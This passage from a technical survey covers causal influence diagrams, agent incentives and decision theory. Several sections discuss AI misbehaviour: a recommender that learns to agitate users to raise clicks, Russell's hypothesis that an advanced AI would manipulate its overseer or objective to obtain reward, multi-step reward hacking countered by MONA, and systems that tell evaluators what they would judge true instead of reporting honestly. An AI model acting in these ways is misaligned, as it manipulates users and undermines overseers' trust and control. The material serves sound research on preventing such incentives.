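The original predictor may not need repair. Critics of counterfactual fairness object that it rules out decisions that a sensitive attribute affects through a reasonable predictor. Carey and colleagues discuss a car insurer whose risk estimates depend on a driver's address, which depends on race. They consider a more lenient test, under which there is an incentive for unfairness only if an attribute has both a response incentive and positive value of information. The grade predictor passes this test in its original form. Whether it should pass depends on whether a student's school is a legitimate basis for admission, which the diagram cannot settle.

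### Influence by way of a variable

To define instrumental control incentives, we need to separate the routes by which a decision affects utility. Suppose the umbrella owner's satisfaction is 100, minus 40 if she carries the umbrella and minus 100 if her clothes get wet. This gives the same utilities as before, but clothes are now a separate node, with arrows from the weather and the umbrella.

After a rain forecast, she takes the umbrella. We can ask what would happen if she left it at home. We can also ask what would happen if she carried it but her clothes got as wet as they would have without it. In the next table, the first column determines whether she has the burden of carrying the umbrella, and the second determines how wet her clothes get.

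| Choice that determines the burden | Choice that determines the clothes | Expected utility after a rain forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take | Take | 60 |
| Take | Leave | 100 − 40 − 63.2 = −3.2 |
| Leave | Take | 100 |
| Leave | Leave | 100 − 63.2 = 36.8 |

The second row is a *nested counterfactual*. Write X_d for the value that X would have under do(D = d). Then U_{X_d} is the utility that results if X takes that value while the decision affects everything else as it actually does under the policy. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in the situation o if, for every optimal policy π and some option d,

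E_π[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π[U | o]

Since −3.2 differs from 60, there is an instrumental control incentive on the clothes. The difference of 63.2 is what the umbrella contributes by keeping her dry. This is a *natural indirect effect* of the decision on utility, a term Pearl introduced in 2001.

The definition uses both readings of a decision, as a policy and as an intervention. The policy has to come first because we need it to find the actual choice to compare with d and the effects that don't go through X. The intervention do(D = d) then fixes the decision's value, but only for computing X. In the second row, she is carrying the umbrella because her policy was to take it given that forecast, but her clothes are in the state they would be in if somebody had made her leave it at home.

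The two expected utilities only have to differ, so an agent may have an instrumental control incentive on something it wants to keep low, such as user complaints.

### The criterion for instrumental control incentives

A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Checking this doesn't require computing the minimal reduction first, because removing information links changes only paths into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision can't return to it.

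To prove this, first suppose no path leads from the decision to X. Then X_d is the same as X. If instead no path leads from X to utility, then changing X does not affect utility. In both cases, the two sides of the definition are equal. If a path does run from the decision through X to utility, let the decision be 0 or 1 and let every later variable on the path copy the one before it. Choosing 1 is the only optimal policy and gives a utility of 1, but if X behaved as though the decision were 0, utility would be 0.

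The next table applies all three concepts to the umbrella problem. It includes the colleague who repeats the radio forecast and adds a stranger who guesses the forecast from her umbrella.

| | Positive value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forecast | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colleague's report | No | No | No |
| Clothes | Yes | No | Yes |
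| Stranger's guess | No | No | No |

Her policy affects the stranger's guess every day, but the guess doesn't affect her satisfaction, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it. The definition excludes such side effects by design, however large. A 2025 revision of the paper by Carey and colleagues, now titled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, adds *impact incentives*, which cover what an agent affects whether or not it has a use for it.

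### Recommending posts

The designers of the algorithm that recommends posts want it to adapt to the user's interests without manipulating them. The algorithm chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions and on the clicks, but not on the original opinions.

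Suppose a user starts out calm. Over a month, calm users click on 30% of political posts and 40% of other posts. Political posts make users agitated, and agitated users click on 60% of political posts. The algorithm does best by showing political posts, which gives a click rate of 60%. If it showed the same posts but the user's opinions developed as they would have with other posts, the user would stay calm and the rate would be only 30%, so half of the clicks depend on changing the user's opinions.

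Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The predicted click rate is now 30% for political posts and 40% for other posts, so the algorithm shows the other posts. The posts can still affect opinions, but no path leads from the influenced opinions to the reward.

The repair works only if the model predicts what the *original* user would click on. If its training data came mostly from users who were already agitated, it would predict 60% for political posts, and the algorithm would show them again even without an instrumental control incentive on opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it individually. Carey and colleagues warn more generally about proxies, since an agent with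 an incentive to control one variable may act just as if it had an incentive to control another that tends to move with it.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) turns the repair into a general training method. The designer marks part of the environment as a delicate state, such as the user's opinions, and chooses a baseline action. The agent's objective then includes only the effects of its action along permitted paths, with the delicate state developing as it would under the baseline. In the invented example, if the baseline is to show non-political posts, political posts again score 30% and other posts 40%. Manipulation would still earn a reward in the environment, but the training objective doesn't count it. The method simulates these effects in a causal model, so the designer needs a model of how posts change opinions.

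Concerns about more advanced systems have the same structure. Stuart Russell has hypothesised that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its objective function or its human overseer to obtain reward. Everitt and colleagues interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the objective function or the overseer's behaviour.

### Different diagrams for the same distributions

To apply either criterion, we need to know which arrows the diagram contains. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues give two pairs of diagrams. Within each pair, the diagrams have the same probabilities under every policy but give the agent different incentives.

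The diagrams in the first pair differ only in whether there is an arrow from X to utility. The decision D is 0 or 1, and X copies it. The true diagram has the arrow, and U = X + D. The other diagram does not, and U = 2D. Both give X = 0 and U = 0 when D = 0, and X = 1 and U = 2 when D = 1, so they cannot be distinguished under any policy.

In both models, the only optimal choice is 1. If X instead behaves as though the agent had chosen 0, utility in the true model falls from 2 to 0 + 1 = 1, so there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In the other model, utility stays at 2, so there is no such incentive. Everitt and colleagues say that X also has positive value of control in the true model. This is true only if X can take a value above 1. If X can only be 0 or 1, the agent already gets the maximum utility of 2, and controlling X adds nothing.

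We could make the same mistake with the recommendation algorithm. In the invented example, political posts always agitate the user, so we could leave out the arrow from opinions to clicks and state that political posts get a click rate of 60% and other posts 40%. This diagram would predict the right number of clicks for any policy, but an auditor who relied on it would conclude that the algorithm has no incentive to influence opinions.

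The diagrams in the second pair differ in the direction of one arrow. In the true diagram, Y is a random variable with values 0 and 1, X copies Y, the agent sees X before choosing D, and utility is X + D. In the other diagram, X is random and Y copies X. Again, all distributions agree. If Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the agent chooses D = 1 and gets an average utility of 1.5. In the true diagram, setting Y to 1 would raise this to 2, so control of Y is worth 0.5. In the reversed diagram, changing Y has no effect on utility.

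The true diagram also admits a response incentive on Y, although this model doesn't have one because D = 1 is best whatever the agent sees. It would have one if the agent instead received a utility of 1 for choosing D = X and 0 otherwise. The agent would then copy X, so in the true model a change in Y would change X and therefore the decision. In the reversed model, intervening on Y would not affect the decision.

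Reversing the arrow between race and high school would hide a response incentive in the same way. A diagram in which the school determines the student's race could fit the university's records perfectly, but it would have no path from race to the predicted grade, so the criterion would wrongly show that the predictor has no incentive to be unfair.

### Why causal effects of the decision are not enough

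All four diagrams in the appendix are causal in Heckerman and Shachter's sense. The arrow between X and Y in the second pair can point either way, like the one between weather and forecast, because the decision affects neither variable. In the first pair, D affects both X and U, but an arrow from D to each accounts for that, and their definition doesn't also require an arrow from X to U.

Such a diagram correctly predicts what will happen if the agent acts differently, which is all the agent needs to choose the best act. The incentive concepts also depend on changes that the agent can't make. A response incentive on race concerns what the predictor would do if a student's race were different, and no prediction can change a student's race. An instrumental control incentive on opinions concerns what would happen if opinions changed while the posts stayed the same, but the algorithm can influence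 opinions only by choosing posts.

An auditor therefore can't determine a system's incentives just by recording what happens under different policies. She would have to change users' opinions by some other means and see whether clicks changed, or know how the system works. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, likewise says that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model. Everitt and colleagues think the difficulty is smaller in practice than it might seem, because many causal relationships follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. This is plausible for the arrow from predicted clicks to reward, which the designers specified themselves, but it doesn't help with the arrow from posts to opinions.

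### Possibility and strength

As with value of control, even a correct graph shows only which incentives are possible. The effect of posts on opinions might raise the click rate by 30 percentage points or by a thousandth of a point, and the diagram would be the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be used to compare the strength of incentives, and that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams.

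An agent may also have an instrumental control incentive that does not affect its choice. With U = X + D, the agent would choose D = 1 even if X had no effect on utility, but it still has an instrumental control incentive on X. In 2015, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed a notion of intention that covers only variables that determine the optimal choice. Everitt and colleagues call that notion more refined than their own, though not properly formalised. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and gives graphical criteria for it. Under its account, intention relates to the reasons an agent chose its policy, while an instrumental control incentive depends on whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from influencing the variable.

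Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, objects that this approach is descriptive, because it identifies the incentives an agent already has in a given causal graph. Su wants to create incentives for AI assistants by making their computing budgets and permissions depend on verified performance, and then to measure whether their behaviour changes. The objection is only partly fair, since the redesigned recommendation algorithm also changes an incentive, but the demand for measurement is reasonable. In Su's experiment, with 240 runs of two language models on 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Allocating resources differently raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The extra resources could explain this improvement even if the models didn't respond to incentives.

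### Several decisions

The definitions and criteria apply to diagrams with one decision. They can still handle a sequence of actions, because Everitt and colleagues count the choice of a whole policy for the sequence as a single decision. One can also assign fixed policies to all later decisions and analyse only the first. Neither method shows directly how incentives at different steps interact when the agent optimises all of them.

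*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) proves a graphical criterion for value of information that covers many diagrams with several decisions. "Soluble" means one can find the best rule for each decision in turn. The paper leaves response incentives, instrumental control incentives and value of control to future work.

*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion for instrumental control incentives to one action at a time. It considers a reinforcement learning agent that might learn a sequence of actions that earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. Ordinary training credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. The agent's action at step i can affect the state at that step, later states and later rewards, all of which lie on paths to the agent's utility. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on every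 state and reward from step i onwards.

Under MONA, the agent's utility for an action consists of its immediate reward and an approval score that reflects the overseer's view of the action's long-term merit. Both depend on the state at step i, so the diagram still admits instrumental control incentives on that state, the immediate reward and the approval. It admits none on later states or rewards. The action can still affect those, just as recommended posts can affect opinions, but they no longer contribute to the agent's utility for that action. The agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a trick that would increase its reward several steps later, unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

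### Optimal policies and honest answers

Both concepts describe agents that act optimally. As Carey and colleagues point out, the analysis therefore doesn't depend on how an agent works internally, provided the agent is good enough at obtaining utility. For the same reason, the analysis can't be used to distinguish between two agents that are both optimal in the same diagram.

Benthall and Lujan list honesty, deception and manipulation among the ideas that researchers have defined with these models. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study how developers could train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. In its example, a system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't base rewards on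 whether answers about sunshine are true. In the diagram, sunshine has arrows to the measurements but not to the utility node.

Friedl and colleagues show that under certain circumstances, developers can give a system an incentive to answer honestly by providing correct feedback during training. But a system might also learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both kinds of system score perfectly, because their answers differ only when the evaluators would be wrong. The paper also proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect.

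## Agents whose policies are learned, predicted or caused

A system like the one that answers questions about the weather gets its policy from training, so the policy depends on the rewards and examples that the developers choose. A gene or a habit can shape a person's policy, and in some decision problems a predictor responds to the agent's policy before the agent chooses. A structural causal influence model can't represent any of these dependencies, because it has no variable for the policy.

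### The policy as a variable

Hammond and colleagues add such a variable. They give every node in a diagram an extra parent, a *mechanism node*, which stands for the function or distribution that sets the node's value given its other parents. A decision's mechanism node stands for the policy. The umbrella diagram gets four mechanism nodes: the climate (how likely rain is), the forecast's accuracy, the owner's tastes (how her satisfaction depends on the weather and the umbrella) and her policy.

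Arrows between mechanism nodes show what the policy responds to. If the probability of rain rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the owner should take the umbrella every day, because leaving it at home would be worth only about 31 even after a dry forecast. If she came to find umbrellas embarrassing, she should never take one. A change in the forecast's accuracy can also change her best policy. Her policy therefore has arrows into it from the climate, the forecast's accuracy and her tastes, none of which responds to her policy or to the other two.

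To draw these arrows, a modeller must assume something about how agents choose. Hammond and colleagues express this assumption as a *rationality relation*, which lists the policies an agent might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. For an agent that maximises expected utility, these are the optimal policies. The list can contain several policies, because optimal policies can tie and an agent that settles for a good enough result might adopt a slightly worse one. A policy can therefore have causes that don't determine it completely.

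With more than one agent, the arrows can form a cycle. In the hiring example, the firm's best rule depends on which workers go to university, and a worker's best rule depends on which graduates the firm hires. A pair of rules is an equilibrium of the game if each rule is best given the other, and there may be several such pairs.

Much research on causal models assumes that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one does not change the others. For example, the way altitude affects temperature is the same in a flat country and a mountainous one. Agents break this assumption, since they change their policies when the world changes.

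### Changes before and after the policy is chosen

Hammond and colleagues call a change to the model *pre-policy* if agents can take it into account when they choose their policies, and *post-policy* if the policies are already fixed. Suppose somebody replaces the umbrella owner's forecast with a coin flip, where heads means rain and tails means dry weather.

| | Policy | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
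| Forecast is right 80% of the time | Follow it | 78.8 |
| Coin flip, introduced after she chooses her policy | Follow it | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 70 = 65 |
| Coin flip, introduced before she chooses her policy | Never take the umbrella | 70 |

The coin flip costs her 13.8 if she doesn't know about it and 8.8 if she does.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, explain the distinction with an agent that faces the same situation many times and learns only from earlier rounds. If a single round changes after the agent has finished learning, its policy can't adapt in time, but if every round changes, the agent can learn a new policy. So if the coin replaces the forecast on one morning, the umbrella owner follows the coin, but if it replaces the forecast permanently, she eventually stops following it.

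Value of control applies to changes made before the policy is chosen, while response incentives and instrumental control incentives apply to changes made with the policy held fixed. An auditor could therefore look for a response to a variable by changing it in the inputs of a trained system, but would have to retrain the system to measure the value of controlling that variable.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) points out that earlier work made every intervention visible either to all agents or to none, and extends the framework to interventions that only some agents know about. Suppose the umbrella owner knows about the coin and stops carrying an umbrella, but a colleague still believes that she follows a good forecast. When she arrives without an umbrella, he concludes that the chance of rain is about 0.10, although it is 0.3. The same paper uses causal games to represent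 commitment, where an agent gains an advantage over others by fixing its policy before the game begins.

### Telling a decision node from a chance node

So far, the modeller has declared which nodes are decisions. Kenton and colleagues propose identifying them by experiment instead. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gives the mouse a chance of

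0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

of finding the cheese, and going left gives it 0.3. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will go left. It will also go left if they make the floor so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side.

The mouse's policy thus responds to two mechanisms, the ice and the placing of the cheese. To find out which node is the mouse's utility, Kenton and colleagues cut causal links and see whether the response survives. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is *terminal* if

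- V's mechanism still responds to W's when W no longer affects anything downstream; and
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's when V no longer affects anything downstream.

If the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice. The arrow from the ice to the policy therefore fails the first condition, so the mouse cares about its position only as a means to something else. Getting the cheese has no effects in this model, so the arrow from its mechanism to the policy passes the first condition. That arrow also passes the second, because if the mouse's choices did not affect where it went, it would have no reason to respond to where the cheese was placed.

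A node is a decision if its mechanism has a terminal arrow coming in, and a utility if its mechanism has a terminal arrow going out. All other nodes are chance nodes. The mouse's position is a chance node because the ice doesn't become more slippery when the cheese moves. Similarly, a rock with exactly the right shape to block a pipe won't change shape if somebody widens the pipe.

By this test, a decision can have both a distribution and causes. The experimenters can predict that the mouse will go right, and they know why. Its choice counts as a decision because the prediction would change if going right had different consequences. This fits the practical reason for leaving a decision node without a distribution, which was that the utilities and the rest of the diagram determine the distribution.

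Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. Agents must choose optimally in every situation, break ties consistently, be able to learn about each change and not share a utility. If a person and a robot want exactly the same outcome, the procedure classifies them as one agent. It can also miss an agent by misclassifying its action as a chance event. This can happen when the action affects only a second agent's utility, and the second agent's action affects the first agent's utility.

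The result also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy usually stays fixed after training.

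*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a criterion that doesn't depend on how a system came about. The criterion is whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs in a POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent has only partial information about a changing state. Even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it influences the hidden state, although it can't influence its real environment. Kenton and colleagues would find nothing to test in that machine, since its actions have no consequences that an experimenter could change.

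### A response that the original diagram leaves out

Mechanism nodes also reveal a gap in the incentive criteria. Everitt and colleagues redesigned a recommendation algorithm so that it is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts. In their diagram, the algorithm has no instrumental control incentive on the user's influenced opinions.

Suppose, however, that the separate model learns from past users' clicks. If political posts became better at agitating people, and agitated people clicked on more political posts, the model would learn to predict more clicks on those posts and the algorithm would show more of them. The algorithm's policy would therefore respond to how posts change opinions. Kenton and colleagues say that one can interpret this as influencing the user in a goal-directed way. They conclude that the graphical criteria are reliable only when no mechanism other than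 a policy responds to another mechanism. The original diagram doesn't show how developers obtained the click model, so one can't tell from the diagram whether the model violates this condition.

### Newcomb's problem

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use mechanism nodes to study predictions of an agent's choice. They note that their models are not influence diagrams, because the models assign the decision a probability distribution. They ask how an expected-utility calculation should use that distribution.

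In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right in 99% of earlier cases put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. In MacDermott and colleagues' graph, arrows run from the agent's policy to the agent's choice and to the mechanism behind the prediction. Arrows also run from the choice and the prediction to the payoff.

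Let q be the probability that the million is in the box. There are three ways to compare the options:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition on the act | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000 |
| Intervene on the act | 1,000,000 × q | 1,000,000 × q + 1,000 |
| Intervene on the policy | $990,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that conditions on its act treats the act as evidence about its policy, and so about the prediction. An agent that intervenes on its act cuts the arrow from policy to choice, so the choice gives no evidence about what is in the box. This agent should take both boxes, which gains it an extra $1,000 whatever q is. An agent that intervenes on its policy affects the payoff through both the choice and the prediction, and it should take one box because of the policy's effect on the prediction.

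The agent observes nothing before choosing, so its only policies are "take one box" and "take both". Fixing a value and adopting a rule therefore look like the same choice in this problem, but they lead to opposite recommendations.

Intervening on the policy can give a different result from conditioning on the act. In the smoking gene story, the woman's policy can't influence her genes, though the gene may influence her policy. If smoking gives her 10 units of pleasure, the policy of smoking is worth −4 and the policy of abstaining −14, the same values as when she intervened on the act. The predictor differs from the gene because the prediction depends on the policy.

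The same method applies to the traveller whom Death pursues to Damascus or Aleppo. If Death responds to her policy, "go to Aleppo" and "stay in Damascus" each give her a 10% chance of survival. If she can also toss a coin that Death can't foresee, the policy of following the coin gives her a 50% chance. She can work this out without assigning a probability to her own choice.

All of this depends on what the policy node stands for. If the agent is a computer program and the predictor reads its code on Monday, installing a new rule on Sunday changes the prediction, but installing one on Tuesday doesn't. An agent that first thinks about the problem on Tuesday can intervene on its policy in the relevant sense only if its rule was already present, in some form, when the predictor read the code.

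### Observations, twins and logical causes

MacDermott and colleagues consider two further problems. In the first, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing the million. In the second, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

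When the boxes are transparent, the agent already knows what the second box contains, so conditioning on the act gives the same advice as intervening on it: take both. But agents that reason this way rarely see a million. They receive $11,000 on average. If they could commit in advance to taking one box whenever the second box was full, they would average

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

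because they could still take the $1,000 when the million was missing. To act as it would have wanted to commit itself, an agent has to evaluate whole policies and also stop conditioning on what it sees. MacDermott and colleagues argue that evaluating policies would make little difference by itself, since an agent that takes the full box as given has no reason to consider how its policy affects whether the box is full.

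The twin raises a different question: what does an intervention on a policy change? If it changes only the physical program in one player, the twin's program stays as it was. If it changes what this source code does wherever it runs, the twin's behaviour changes too. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, recommends the second kind of intervention. Causal decision theory intervenes on a physical fact about what the agent's body does, while functional decision theory intervenes on a logical fact about what its decision function does. MacDermott and colleagues classify six theories by their answers to these questions:

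| Method of evaluation | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition on the act and the observation | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the act, given the observation | Both | Both | Defect |
| Intervene on the act logically, given the observation | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Condition on the policy | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the policy physically | One box | One box | Defect |
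| Intervene on the policy logically (functional decision theory) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The methods also need different data. To condition on acts, an experimenter only has to observe similar agents and record their results. To learn the effects of interventions on acts, she has to randomize the acts in a way that the predictor couldn't have foreseen. For physical interventions on policies, she has to randomize the policies. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain how to learn the effects of logical interventions, even in principle. This is a serious disadvantage for functional decision theory as a guide to action. They suggest that conditioning on the policy is probably an adequate substitute, since the two methods seem to give different advice only in problems whose definition is doubtful, such as the smoking gene.

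Letting the prediction depend on the policy also removes a contradiction. Suppose the predictor with transparent boxes tried to predict only whether the agent would take one box. An agent with the rule "take one box if and only if the million is missing" would make every such prediction wrong. The graph would contain a cycle, because the prediction would affect the choice and the choice would affect the prediction. Predicting how the agent would respond to a full box avoids the cycle, because that response is part of the agent's policy.

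### Spohn's reflexive models

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 against giving acts probabilities in decision models. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Unlike ordinary decision models, his *reflexive* models include the causes of the act, by representing how the agent's decision situation (its beliefs, desires and intentions) leads to it.

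If the predictor responds to the same situation that leads to the act, that situation is a common cause of the prediction and the choice. An agent that evaluates its options in the reflexive model can consider the effects of being in a situation that leads to taking one box, which include a full opaque box. MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between Spohn's proposal and the version of functional decision theory that keeps observations fixed.

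The proposal doesn't require backward causation, but the agent must form its intention before the prediction is made, because a later intention can't have caused the prediction. A traditional causal decision theorist can accept Spohn's graph and still say that the agent can no longer affect the contents of the box by the time it chooses. The remaining disagreement is whether the agent is choosing its act or the situation that produces the act.

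### Models that learn to act from records

A *sequence model*, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in a series from the items before it. If the series includes actions, the model learns a probability distribution over them. A developer can make the model act by sampling from this distribution, in which case the decision has a probability from the start.

*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can lead a model to false conclusions when it treats its own actions as evidence. In an invented example, a meteorologist always knows whether it will rain, which happens on 30% of days. If it will rain, she takes an umbrella and then has lunch indoors. Otherwise, she leaves the umbrella at home and has lunch outdoors. A model trained on records of both choices and the weather then makes the same choices for somebody else, without any information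 about the weather.

The model starts by drawing "take the umbrella" with probability 0.3. In the records, an umbrella always meant rain, so conditioning on the umbrella gives

P(rain | umbrella) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0) = 1

and the model moves lunch indoors. But this umbrella came from a random draw, and the chance of rain is still 0.3. On 21% of days, the model plans for rain and the weather is dry. On another 21%, it plans for dry weather and it rains.

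The formula would be right for somebody watching the meteorologist, because it includes a factor for how she chooses, and her choice depends on the weather. That factor should be removed for the model, whose choice doesn't depend on the weather. Ortega and colleagues propose that the model treat its own actions as interventions and condition only on what it observes. After drawing the umbrella, it should keep the probability of rain at 0.3. If it then receives a report of dark clouds, it should raise that probability.

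The problem arises because the meteorologist had information that the model lacks. If she had chosen using only information that the model also receives, plus independent chance, seeing an action and doing it would support the same predictions, and the model could safely condition on its own actions. Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a model to distinguish seeing from doing. The model learns to condition on actions when its feedback comes from what the expert actually did, and to treat them as interventions when its feedback comes from what the expert would have done in its place. In the example, the model would pick the umbrella itself, and the meteorologist would then say where she would have lunch that day. Because the umbrella would no longer predict her answer, the model would learn to ignore it.

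### Whether agency depends on the modeller

Some critics doubt that there is a fact about what a system is trying to do. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main target is *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and three co-authors. In that paper, a decision is directed toward a utility to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises that utility.

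Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the mouse's behaviour in a small maze doesn't settle whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. They also object that causal influence diagrams presume that an agent's behaviour is uncaused. Two mice competing for the same cheese influence each other, and calculating what each should do quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible choices grows.

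In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, information links are causal arrows into the decision, and mechanism nodes let the policy itself have causes, including other agents' policies. The complaint about uncaused behaviour is therefore too strong. The amount of computation needed to find equilibria limits what people can calculate, but it doesn't show that the mice lack goals.

The point about what the mouse wants is harder to answer, and Kenton and colleagues accept a version of it. If a modeller leaves out the mouse's true utility but includes one of its causes, their procedure labels that cause as the utility. If she leaves out a decision, it labels the decision's effects as decisions. Once she has chosen the variables and interventions, though, she can still be wrong about whether a policy responds, and an experiment can correct her. She can also test some of the finer distinctions by adding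 variables, for example by feeding the mouse beforehand to see whether it still goes right.

Rajcic and Søgaard also examine attempts to find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This suggests different weights can serve the same goal, but it doesn't affect a test like Kenton and colleagues', which looks only at how behaviour changes.

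Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explicitly define agency in terms of prediction. A mechanism counts as an agent relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality if it always responds as that standard requires. By this definition, every mechanism is an agent relative to a constant utility function, since any behaviour is then optimal. Such a description never makes a false prediction because it rules out no behaviour. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour also changes in response to other mechanisms.

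They use this definition to ask when a group of agents forms a single agent. Their first example is a reinforcement learning system with a *critic* that predicts the reward for each action and an *actor* that picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only objective is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to get a high prediction. A diagram that treats the critic as the sole agent therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on the reward, yet the system as a whole adjusts its actions to increase the reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a simpler diagram with one agent also describes the system correctly. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for a one-step problem. They show that changes to the mechanisms have matching effects in the two models, and that the combined agent responds optimally with the reward as its utility. The simpler diagram does admit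 an instrumental control incentive on the reward.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that combining parts whose mechanisms don't respond to anything doesn't produce a non-trivial agent, provided the two models correspond in certain ways.

In a simulation, the experimenters test whether countries behave like agents. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total vote on how much to pollute. The experimenters change the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and then predict each country's pollution by treating the country as an agent with its own utility function. They compare this with a prediction that nothing will change.

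| Voting system | Error when countries are agents | Error when nothing changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for their effect on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator (one citizen, picked at random, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents works well under the first two systems but fails under the third, random dictatorship. The simulation favours the approach in one respect, because the countries' assumed utility functions have the same form as the citizens' real ones. But the failure shows that describing a group as an agent isn't always enough to make it a useful one.
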